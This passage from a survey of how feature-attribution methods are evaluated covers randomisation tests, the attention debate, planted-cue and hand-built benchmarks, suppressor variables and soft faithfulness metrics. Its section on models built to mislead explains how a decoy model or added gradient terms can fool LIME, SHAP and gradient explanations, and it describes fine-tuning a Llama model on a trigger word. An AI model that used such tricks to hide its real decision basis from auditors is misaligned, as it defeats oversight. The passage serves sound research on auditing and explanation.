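As expected, smoothing made the gradient-based maps from before and after randomisation more similar, while the similarity for guided backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If the averaging removed most of the noise, noise explains only about a tenth of the gap. Using more than 50 copies made little further difference. Smoothing also changes the method the researcher is testing from the plain gradient to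 SmoothGrad.

The "efficient" version avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. Hedström and colleagues reset the whole network at once and measure whether the map has become more complex. They sort the scores into bins, let $p_i$ be the share of scores in bin $i$, and compute the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. The result is the relative increase from the original map $e$ to the new map $\hat e$:

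$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

They expect a faithful method to have a high $q$, because a random network should give a less informative map. However, the bins do not record where the scores are in the image. If a map's high scores move from a bird to the sky after the reset but the distribution of scores stays the same, $q$ is zero. It is also zero for an edge detector, whose map does not change, so the measure cannot distinguish the two cases.

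The new test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing one of the best-known verdicts. A random attribution, included as a control, ranked lower than it had on the original test, but GradCAM, SmoothGrad and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation sometimes ranked below it by small margins. No method was best on every combination of network and data.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the three tests from 0 to 1. They call a test reliable if its results stay steady when they disturb the input or the network slightly and change when they disturb it severely. They tried 16 combinations of data, network and attribution methods. In every combination, one of the new versions scored highest, but each new version scored below the original test in four. Many of the differences were small, and the highest score was 0.74. These scores measure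 how consistently a test behaves, so a test could score well and still consistently rank the wrong method first.

### From sensitivity to faithfulness

Even a perfectly reliable randomisation test could not rank methods by faithfulness, because it would give an attribution and its opposite the same result, although at most one of them can have the right order. Multiplying every score by −1 reverses the feature rankings both before and after the reset, so the rank correlation between the two maps stays the same.

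*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, calls sensitivity to the model's weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. It is necessary only for a method in general, not for each image, because a trained network and a random one may happen to rely on the same pixels.

Researchers do not always keep to this limit. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) concludes from its low correlations only that its maps depend on what the network learned. But *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes a similarly low correlation as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which does not follow.

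A yes-or-no test also requires deciding how much change is enough. Hedström and colleagues report that the attributions from every method they tested changed to some degree, so all the methods passed, including guided backpropagation, which had failed in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. If any change is enough, the test rules out little besides methods that ignore the model altogether. Requiring a larger change means knowing how much the reset altered the network's reliance on each part of the image, which is the information an attribution method is supposed to provide.

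### Models built to mislead

Researchers can also replace the model with one designed to deceive. Ju and colleagues describe two attacks of this kind. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploit the fact that many attribution methods query the model with altered inputs. They train a detector to recognise such inputs and send them to a second model. With $f$ as the model that makes the real decisions and $\psi$ as the decoy, the combined model is

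$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real input,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks altered.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a lender's model $f$ rejects applicants from certain postcodes and ignores everything else, while the decoy $\psi$ uses only income. Leave-one-out would then give these hypothetical results for an applicant with a low income from one of those postcodes:

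| Application | Model that responds | Probability of rejection | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | $f$ | 0.90 | – |
| Postcode removed | $\psi$ | 0.90 | 0 |
| Income removed | $\psi$ | 0.20 | 0.70 |

According to the scores, income is the only reason for the decision, although the lender decides every real application by postcode. The subtraction is correct, since removing income does lower the combined model's output. The mistake is to treat the effect of removal as the reason for a decision about a complete application. This is a stronger counterexample than a pair of models that make the same predictions, because $f$ itself produces every real decision.

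In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models Is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) mislead gradient-based methods by adding a second model to the original. The second model gives every class the same output, so the predictions stay the same. But it has large gradients at chosen places, such as the marker that BERT puts at the start of a text, and the combined model's gradients then point to the marker. A tiny output can have a steep slope. For example, $0.001\sin(100{,}000\,x)$ never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 100. Adding this function to a classifier would hardly affect the output, but its slope could dominate the gradient.

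Both attacks prove that a method can mislead, which is enough to refute any claim that its scores are faithful for every model. They do not show how often it misleads on models that nobody designed to fool it. A developer debugging their own classifier is unlikely to encounter a hidden decoy. An auditor has more reason to worry, because the company under audit may gain from hiding the real reasons for its decisions.

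Ju and colleagues reply that the attacks work only if people use attribution methods without looking at the model. They consider a deep network a "black box" because its calculations, though accessible, are too complicated to understand. Someone who can inspect the lender's system would see the detector and the decoy and know not to trust the scores.

This reply answers the attack for the developer, but an outside auditor often cannot inspect the model. A company may let the auditor submit applications and receive decisions while keeping the code and weights secret. Even with access, the auditor may find no separate detector, because the company could have trained a single network to imitate the whole system. The auditor would then have to find the switch in the network's calculations, which Ju and colleagues themselves describe as too complicated for people to understand.

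An auditor without access can still make the deception harder, for example by comparing real applications that differ in postcode but are otherwise similar. The detector should classify both as real and send them to $f$, so the effect of the postcode would appear in the decisions. Finding enough such pairs may be difficult, and applicants from different postcodes often differ in income or housing, which also affect a lender's decision.

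### The debate about attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) replaced only the attention weights of a trained text classifier and kept the rest of the model fixed. They searched for very different weights that left the model's prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They also found that the original weights often agreed only weakly with gradient scores. They inferred from these two results that attention weights do not explain predictions.

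The search result is easy to reproduce in a small example. Suppose a classifier gives each word a value $v_i$ for how negative it is and outputs $\alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the attention weights on "tedious" and "dull".

| Values of "tedious" and "dull" | Output with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Output with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
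| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

In the first row, swapping the weights does not change the output because the two words provide the same evidence. But with the original weights, "tedious" contributed 0.81 of the 0.90 output. The alternative weights show that the classifier could have reached the same output in another way. To conclude that the original weights explain nothing, Jain and Wallace need the premise that weights explain a prediction only if no very different weights would have produced it.

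Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reject that premise in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argue that an explanation can be valid without being the only one. They also object to changing the attention weights separately for each input, because a classifier learns its attention weights together with its other parts. Weights changed this way may not correspond to any model that training would produce. They therefore trained complete alternative models to make similar predictions with different attention. They also checked whether a classifier needs attention by giving every word the same weight. If its accuracy hardly changes, the task is a poor test of whether attention explains anything.

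Which side is right about the alternative weights depends on how a reader interprets them. The first row of the table shows that attending to "dull" instead of "tedious" would have given the same negative label. The weight of 0.9 therefore cannot mean that the review was labelled negative because the classifier attended to "tedious" instead of "dull". It could still mean, more narrowly, that most of the output came from the value assigned to "tedious".

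The weak agreement with gradients is evidence against attention only if gradients are accurate and measure the same thing as attention. Using another attribution method as the standard is the same mistake as in the perturbation tests. Leave-one-out could also disagree with attention in the example. If deleting "tedious" shifts all the attention to "dull", the output stays at 0.90, so the leave-one-out score for "tedious" is zero, compared with an attention weight of 0.9. The leave-one-out score measures the effect of deleting the word, while the attention weight describes how the classifier combined the values when both words were present.

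Wiegreffe and Pinter propose training a complete alternative model. This makes the comparison fairer but still does not show how the original model worked, because the second model may make the same predictions from different evidence. For example, a retrained classifier may switch to a duplicate of the feature the original used.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections also do not establish that attention explains predictions, and their title claims only that the case against it is unproven. The stronger conclusion requires the premise that the weight on a position measures the contribution of the word at that position. DeYoung and colleagues noted that information mixes between words, which casts doubt on this premise. In "a sometimes tedious film", the representation at "film" may contain much of what the network took from "tedious". The network could then place nearly all its attention on "film"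 and still base its prediction on "tedious".

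## Tests with planted ground truth

None of the tests so far can compare a method's scores with the true scores. Researchers can get closer to the true scores by altering the data so that a model can succeed only by using a known cue, or by building a model by hand so that its whole calculation is known. Both approaches replace human annotations as the standard of comparison.

### Data that force a model to use a cue

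Planting a cue that always accompanies one label does not establish which features a model uses, because the model may have other ways to predict the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give an example from earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, who used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. Adebayo and colleagues treated the background as the only correct region to highlight. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on this data set, it could classify the pictures from either the background or the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been correct.

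Zhou and colleagues first weaken the link between the original features and the labels. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a model using only the original features has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. They then add a cue, such as a watermark, to every image with a positive label. If $r=0.5$, the labels are random, so a model that classifies 95% of 200 test images correctly must have used the watermark, because the chance of guessing that many is negligible.

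A model can also use the absence of a cue. If positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom, the model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the areas of all the cues together as the correct region $R$, and measure the share of the attribution inside it:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i\in R}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|}.$$

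In one test, researchers trained 100 convolutional networks on photographs of similar bird species with random labels, using five kinds of cue to the label: a watermark, blurring, noise, a change in brightness and a shift in hue. In the 70% of runs that exceeded 95% accuracy, close to 100% of the attribution should have fallen on the region altered by the cue. None of the five attribution methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) did this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but a uniform map would have averaged 40%, because the region covered 40% of the image on average. Most methods were also better at detecting a watermark than its absence.

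For text, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A classifier with attention reached over 97% accuracy, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. The articles' share of attention averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs. In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. They received 12.0% of the attention, and the uninformative articles in the first half received 12.6%.

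This classifier mixes information between words before it applies attention, so the weight on "beer" may partly reflect the article before it. But anyone who read the weights as word scores would miss the article, the only cue the classifier could have used.

### Shortcuts of one and two words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added 20% artificial examples to the original data, so that the model learned both the original task and a shortcut. They used SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest shortcut, a single invented token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label.

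Bastings and colleagues ran two checks on each model. The model had to classify nearly all texts containing the shortcut correctly, and a model trained only on the original data had to do no better than chance on those texts. All the models passed. They then measured precision, the share of shortcut tokens among the one or two highest-scoring tokens. The table shows the results on SST-2 for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

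| Attribution method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: two tokens | LSTM: order | BERT: one token | BERT: two tokens | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | **0.99** | **0.99** | **1.00** |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | **1.00** | 0.76 | **0.92** | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, special token as reference | **1.00** | **0.87** | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
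| LIME, 3,000 samples | **1.00** | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The methods in the first two rows use the same derivatives and differ only in how they combine them into one score per token. In the mean, positive and negative derivatives cancel out. Someone who tested only the mean would therefore have dismissed the gradient on BERT, even though the other version was nearly perfect there. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may not be reliable.

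The two checks are weaker for shortcuts with two tokens. Every text in the artificial test set contains both, so a model that used only one of them could still classify every text correctly. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by putting single tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, but the checks do not measure whether it worked. The gradient had a precision of 0.50 on the LSTM, the same score a faithful method would get if the network used only one token. The network probably used both, because other methods often found both tokens in it. Testing the model on texts with one of the tokens removed would give a clearer answer.

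### Networks with weights set by hand

A model with perfect accuracy may use only part of the evidence the researcher planted. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data but used only the objects at the edge. Scoring attribution maps on whether they highlight both would penalise a map that correctly highlights only the edge objects.

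Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the weights of a network themselves. It counts the pixels of several known colours and reports the most common colour. Its basic part recognises a whole number $N$, using the function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

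For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ exceeds $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N(x)$ is 1 only at $x=N$. The network adds the results for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU again. The result is 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, and the background does not matter.

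An attribution method passes if its F1 score against the coloured patches is at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients passed when the reference input had the true background colour and failed when it was black. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a Shapley-based method for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often failed to distinguish those that counted for the predicted colour from those that counted against it.

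Integrated Gradients succeeds partly because its formula multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, which is zero wherever the image matches the reference input. If the reference input has the background colour, every background pixel gets a score of zero, whatever the network does. Black may also be a fair reference for a different question, which is how changing the background to black affects the output. In one version of the network, colours outside the design, including black, cause unpredictable outputs. Changing the background to black then affects the output, so a non-zero background score is correct for that question.

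The design also creates an unusual problem for gradients. Between whole numbers, $I_N$ rises in a straight line to a peak at $N$ and then falls, so each matching colour lies on a sharp peak, where the derivative does not exist and the software has to assign a value. Inputs to a trained network rarely land exactly on such a point. Zhang and colleagues accept that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. They use it to refute claims that a method works on every model of a given type, which takes only one failure, and they do not treat a pass as proof of faithfulness.

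### Results on built and trained models

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) provide small hand-built networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. In one task, a second feature can cancel the effect of the first, just as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. The table gives the average squared difference from their reference scores, where lower is better.

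| Attribution method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME, with few non-zero scores | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |

Integrated Gradients ranks clearly last on the hand-built network but narrowly first on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network cancels a feature within a single unit, which reduces the gradient to zero, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units. However, the trained network did not learn the task perfectly, so the reference scores may not describe it exactly.

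Rankings can also carry over from one model to another. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They trained one of two versions more aggressively, which reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems to 8.0%, from 49.8% for the original model. On a measure of how much attribution fell on the trigger word, leave-one-out scored 1.00 for the aggressively trained version and 0.08 for the other, but the five methods ranked in the same order on both. The milder version's low scores may be partly correct, since the rest of the prompt could have had more influence on that version.

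A known answer is particularly useful for finding programming errors. One hand-built network has features that add the same amount to every class's score and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, should give these features no credit, but its error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step to the wrong output. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On a network whose true contributions were unknown, the same bug could have looked like a weakness of DeepLIFT.

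A planted test is most informative for choosing a method when it resembles the intended use. A researcher who tested only single tokens on an LSTM might choose gradient times input, which found the token in only 29% of cases on BERT. Real shortcuts may be even harder to find. Bastings and colleagues mention film-review classifiers that rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where no single word reveals the label. The tokens they invented also never appear in BERT's original training data, so success with them may not extend to ordinary words. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train a model that must use a known cue, and check that their chosen method finds it before they apply the method to the real model.

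### Several correct answers for AND and OR

Even a fully known function can have several correct sets of scores, as in Sarpong and Commey's example of the product $x_1x_2$. If both features have values of 0 or 1, that product is the logical function AND, which outputs 1 only if both are 1. OR outputs 1 if at least one is. At the input $(1,1)$, with 0 as the replacement value, three standard calculations give these scores for the two features:

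| Function | Leave-one-out | Adding one feature to an empty input | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| OR | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

Leave-one-out measures how the output changes when one feature is removed and the other is kept. Removing either feature changes the output of AND but not of OR, so both features score zero on OR. Adding a feature alone tests whether that feature is enough to change the output, which reverses the scores. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of these two results, so it gives AND and OR the same scores. A benchmark that expects both features to be highlighted would fail leave-one-out on OR, even though leave-one-out's zero scores correctly predict the effect of removing either feature.

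For AND and OR, Lee and colleagues compare each input with a reference input in which all the features are false if the original output was true, or all true if it was false. They divide the change in output equally among the features that differ between the two inputs. They provide no reference scores for more complicated logical formulas because they found it difficult to define a suitable reference input.

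Many of their other reference scores come from removing features in a fixed order, which can also decide the winner. In one task, the weight on a number $x$ depends on a category $c$. Suppose the weight is 1 when $c=0$ and 3 when $c=1$. At $x=1$ and $c=1$, the output is 3, and there are several ways to divide it:

| Calculation | Score for $x$ | Score for $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set $x$ to 0 first, then $c$ | 3 | 0 |
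| Set $c$ to 0 first, then $x$ | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 1 |

Lee and colleagues use the first row as the correct answer for this task, but in the task with cancelling features they remove the category first. On their hand-built network for this task, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.000 and sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.073. If they had removed the category first here too, the Shapley values in this example would have been closer to the reference scores than an attribution matching the first row. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with a chosen way of sharing credit, so a high error does not necessarily mean that a method misdescribes the network.

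### Data without any signal

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used data with no planted signal. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. In one data set, the sequences contained only full stops and commas. Neither the position nor the identity of a token carried any information about the label, and the models did no better than chance.

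For each of six attribution methods, Kamp and colleagues recorded the position of the highest-scoring token in 1,000 test sequences and combined the results of ten training runs. They then measured how far the distribution of these positions was from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. With full stops and commas, the plain gradient's distance was 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. On ModernBERT, the gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence. With a wider range of punctuation marks, its position bias on ModernBERT was only 0.05, but its bias towards particular marks reached 0.56.

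Kamp and colleagues conclude that such bias probably comes from the attribution method rather than the model, but their design does not establish this. Random labels ensure that position does not predict the label, but the network may still respond more strongly to the first token because of its original training or its random starting weights. A faithful attribution would then rank that token highest. Differences between methods on the same network do not show that the bias comes from the method either, because a gradient and a contribution measure different things.

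They also report that sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method and so did not reveal the gradient's bias. But they calculated both metrics from the probability of the true label, whereas the usual version uses the predicted label. When labels are random, a change in the output raises the true label's probability about as often as it lowers it. The average can therefore be close to zero even if removing a token changes individual outputs a lot.

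### Suppressor variables

A model can benefit from a feature that reveals nothing about the target by itself, like those that the best linear model used to subtract noise in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, start with two features that share a disturbance $\rho$:

$$x_1 = a_1 y + d_1\rho, \qquad x_2 = d_2\rho .$$

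Only $x_1$ contains the target $y$. A linear model with the weights $w_1 = 1/a_1$ and $w_2 = -d_1/(a_1 d_2)$ cancels the disturbance:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = y + \frac{d_1}{a_1}\rho - \frac{d_1}{a_1}\rho = y .$$

The second feature is called a suppressor variable. Wilming and colleagues illustrate it with a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. Let all the coefficients be 1, let $x_2$ record the patient's sex as 0 or 1, and suppose the following four cases are equally common:

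| Disease $y$ | Sex $x_2$ | Marker $x_1$ | Model output $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Sex alone predicts the disease no better than a coin flip. The marker alone allows 75% accuracy, because a value of 1 is ambiguous, and the two together allow 100%. Attribution methods disagree about whether sex is important:

| Measure | Marker $x_1$ | Sex $x_2$ |
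|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values at $(2,1)$, replacement value 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two rows describe what the model uses. The last row describes which features vary with the model's output, which always equals the target in this example. Wilming and colleagues argue that an attribution method should highlight only features that are statistically associated with the target, because people assume such an association when they see a highlighted feature. A clinician who saw a large score for sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

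Wilming and colleagues tested this requirement on 100 data sets, each with 1,000 artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The target affected two areas on the left, and a disturbance affected the upper left and the upper right. Linear classifiers used the upper right to cancel the disturbance. The researchers measured how well each method ranked the pixels associated with the target above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME levelled off at about 0.6. The covariance measure and PatternNet, which applies a similar idea to each layer of a network, came close to 1 when the signal was strongest.

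The gradient was exactly right by the other standard, because it returned the weights of a linear classifier. It scored lower because it correctly showed that the classifier used the upper right. The maps from the best-scoring methods hardly resembled the individual images they were supposed to explain, and Wilming and colleagues suggest that these maps mostly reflected overall patterns in the training data. Such maps may help someone study the disease, but they do little to explain why the model classified a particular patient as ill.

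A follow-up paper, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), derives formulas for the two-feature case and finds that several popular methods give the suppressor a non-zero score. FIRM, which measures how the model's average output varies with a feature's value, gives it exactly zero. In the example, the average is 0.5 for both sexes. The paper also lists Shapley values based on $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a regression explains, as giving the suppressor zero. But fitting a new regression for each set of features in the example gives an $R^2$ of 0.5 for the marker, 0 for sex and 1 for both, so sex gets a Shapley value of 0.25.

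A score of zero would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a patient's sex. For a healthy patient with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$, changing only the recorded sex to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, which is a diagnosis of disease. A researcher looking for risk factors would instead be misled by the score of −1. The same attribution can be right for the auditor and wrong for the researcher, so the dispute is about what "important" should mean.

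Requiring association with the target is also too strict in general, because Wilming and colleagues consider each feature separately. Among patients with a marker value of 1, sex determines who has the disease. Exclusive OR is a more extreme case. If the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, neither coin alone is associated with it, but together they determine it. By the proposed criterion, a correct attribution could not highlight either coin.

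Suppressors can also undermine the tests with altered data. When Zhou and colleagues brightened part of a photograph, they expected all the attribution to fall inside that part. But because photographs vary in brightness, a network can detect the change more reliably by comparing that part with the rest of the photograph. The network would then be using the rest, which has no association with the random labels, just as the diagnostic model uses sex. This may explain some of the attribution outside the altered region for changes in brightness, hue or sharpness. Recognising a watermark requires less comparison with the surroundings, and watermarks showed the most consistent rise in the share of SHAP's attribution inside the region as the networks became more accurate.

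## Unequal terms of comparison

A test can be sound for each of two attribution methods and still compare them unfairly, because methods produce different kinds of scores. One method's scores may be mostly close to zero while another's are spread evenly between 0 and 1, or one method may score every pixel while another scores large blocks. A difference in test results may therefore reflect the form of the scores instead of their faithfulness.

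### Larger scores keep more text

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the scores only to choose a rationale. Two attributions that both pick "tedious" and "film" get the same result, even if one scores the words 0.9 and 0.1 and the other scores each 0.5. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduces soft versions of the two metrics, meant to take the sizes of the scores into account and to make the altered inputs less strange. They blank out a random part of each word's embedding, and the word's score determines how large that part is. *ReAGent* (2024) applies the soft metrics to language models that generate text.

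Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe a version that keeps or blanks out whole words. Every word has a score $\phi_i$ between 0 and 1. In soft sufficiency (Soft-NS), the score is the probability of keeping the word. In soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC), it is the probability of blanking the word out. Let $D(x')$ be the distance between the model's output probabilities for the original text and for an altered text $x'$, and let $D_0$ be that distance when every word is blank. Then

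$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ D_0 - D(x_{\text{kept}})\big)}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D(x_{\text{blanked}})}{D_0}.$$

Higher values are better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. An attribution that gives every word a score of 1 gets 1 on each metric, because Soft-NS then keeps the whole text and Soft-NC blanks out all of it.

An attribution that gives every word a score of 0.6 does not rank the words, but on average it keeps six words in ten. Suppose that one word in a ten-word review contributes 0.55 of the total effect and the other nine contribute 0.05 each. Suppose also that the contributions add up, so that each metric equals the average share of the effect that the kept or blanked words carry. An accurate attribution whose scores equal the contributions then gets $0.55^2 + 9 \times 0.05^2 = 0.325$, while the constant attribution gets 0.6.

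Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each attribution's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

A power above 1 shrinks the scores and a power below 1 enlarges them, but neither changes their order. For a target of 0.3, the constant score needs a power of about 2.36, since $0.6^{2.36} \approx 0.3$. The correction reverses the result in the example:

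| Attribution | Words kept, uncorrected | Metric, uncorrected | Power | Words kept, corrected | Metric, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 0.325 | 0.46 | 3 | 0.529 |
| Constant | 6 | 0.600 | 2.36 | 3 | 0.300 |

Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 targets between 0.05 and 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The next table shows some of their Soft-NS results on IMDb for Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Value Zeroing scores a word by zeroing its representation inside the network. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. The corrected and uncorrected figures are on different scales, so only the order within each column can be compared.

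| Attribution | Words kept, Llama, uncorrected | Soft-NS, Llama, uncorrected | Soft-NS, Llama, corrected | Soft-NS, Mistral, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 | 0.481 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 | 0.401 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 | 0.463 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 | 0.495 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 | 0.526 |

Without the correction, random scores beat all six earlier methods in the comparison, but with it they came last on both models. The correction moved Value Zeroing from last to second on Llama, where it had kept only eight words. Value Zeroing came first on Mistral with the correction.

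The evidence of bias is weaker for Soft-NC. On IMDb with Llama, random scores got an uncorrected Soft-NC of 0.005, in the middle of the earlier methods' range of 0.004 to 0.006, even though they blanked out about four times as many words as most of those methods. Random scores also don't always rank last after the correction. On SST-2 with Mistral, they had the highest corrected Soft-NC, 0.466, ahead of eight attribution methods. Huang and Chan write that random scores do poorly on the corrected metrics, but their figures support this consistently only for Soft-NS.

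Grad-ELLM had the best average corrected Soft-NC on both models. On Llama, this lead depends on BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. No method scored above 0.82 on any of the other four data sets, and Grad-ELLM ranks fourth on average across those four. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of network layers Grad-ELLM uses on the same metrics, an advantage the other methods did not have.

The correction also cannot change a score of exactly zero, which stays at zero under any positive power. A method that gives zero to 80% of the words can therefore never keep more than 20% of them. This rules it out of comparisons at targets above one half, where Huang and Chan found that most methods began to beat random scores.

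### Masks that mark too much

Insertion and deletion depend on the order of the scores but not their size, so they can miss that a map marks far too much of the image. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two masks for the same image of a digit. One marks 25% of the pixels and the other 89%, and the model classifies the image correctly from either set. Both masks had a deletion score of 0.118, and their insertion scores differed by less than 0.01. Once a test has restored or removed the pixels that matter, the order of the remaining pixels has little effect on the output.

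Singh and colleagues propose a metric, MSI, that starts from a base score and subtracts the share of pixels marked. The base score is higher when the marked pixels preserve the prediction and the unmarked pixels do not. The focused mask gets $0.864 - 0.247 = 0.617$ and the oversized mask gets $0.868 - 0.887 = -0.019$. The oversized mask has a slightly higher base score, so the focused mask leads only because of the size penalty.

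This penalty favours methods with compact maps, which is a mistake when the model uses most of the image. A correct mask for a network that counts coloured pixels might have to cover 80% of a picture, and would lose 0.8 points as a result. The penalty also makes the result depend on score size again, because it counts the pixels whose scores reach a threshold (0.5 in the example). Halving every score would keep the pixels in the same order but remove almost all of them from the mask. Singh and colleagues recommend searching for the threshold that gives the highest MSI. They also train their own explanation method on an approximation of MSI, so its good results on that metric are partly circular.

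A simpler control is to take the same number of pixels from every map. Rationales should also be compared at equal length, because a rationale that contains the entire review has a perfect sufficiency score of zero.

### Random sets of the same size

Equal size makes two methods comparable, but both may still be no better than chance. Basu and Chakraborty test for this by calculating a win rate against random word sets. Of their 56 results for attention and gradient in deletion on English texts, 18 had a win rate below 50%, 14 for gradient and four for attention.

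Six of the 18 were within three points of 50%, so chance could explain them. Nine were more than five points below 50%, and the lowest was 29.5%, for gradient on GPT-2 with e-SNLI. The win rate also counts ties as losses, which matters for very short texts. In a five-word sentence, the top 20% is a single word, and one random set in five will be that same word. A random attribution would therefore win only about 40% of the time. Longer texts produce few ties of this kind.

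Without a random control, any method scores well on comprehensiveness if its target model breaks down easily, whichever words the researcher removes. Basu and Chakraborty also tested the written reasoning of larger language models, removing whole steps instead of words. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, the selected steps had a high comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat only 19% of the random selections (the win rate). Basu and Chakraborty counted a comprehensiveness above 0.5 or a win rate above 55% as a good result. The two measures gave different verdicts in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only comprehensiveness was good. That count depends on the thresholds, and a stricter one for comprehensiveness would have reduced it.

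### The number of top features

A researcher who compares rationales of equal size still has to choose the size, and the choice can decide which method wins. Basu and Chakraborty varied the share of words they kept from German texts and measured the win rates on GPT-2:

| Method | 10% kept | 20% kept | 30% kept | 40% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47.2 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
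| Gradient | 54.5 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 42.0 |

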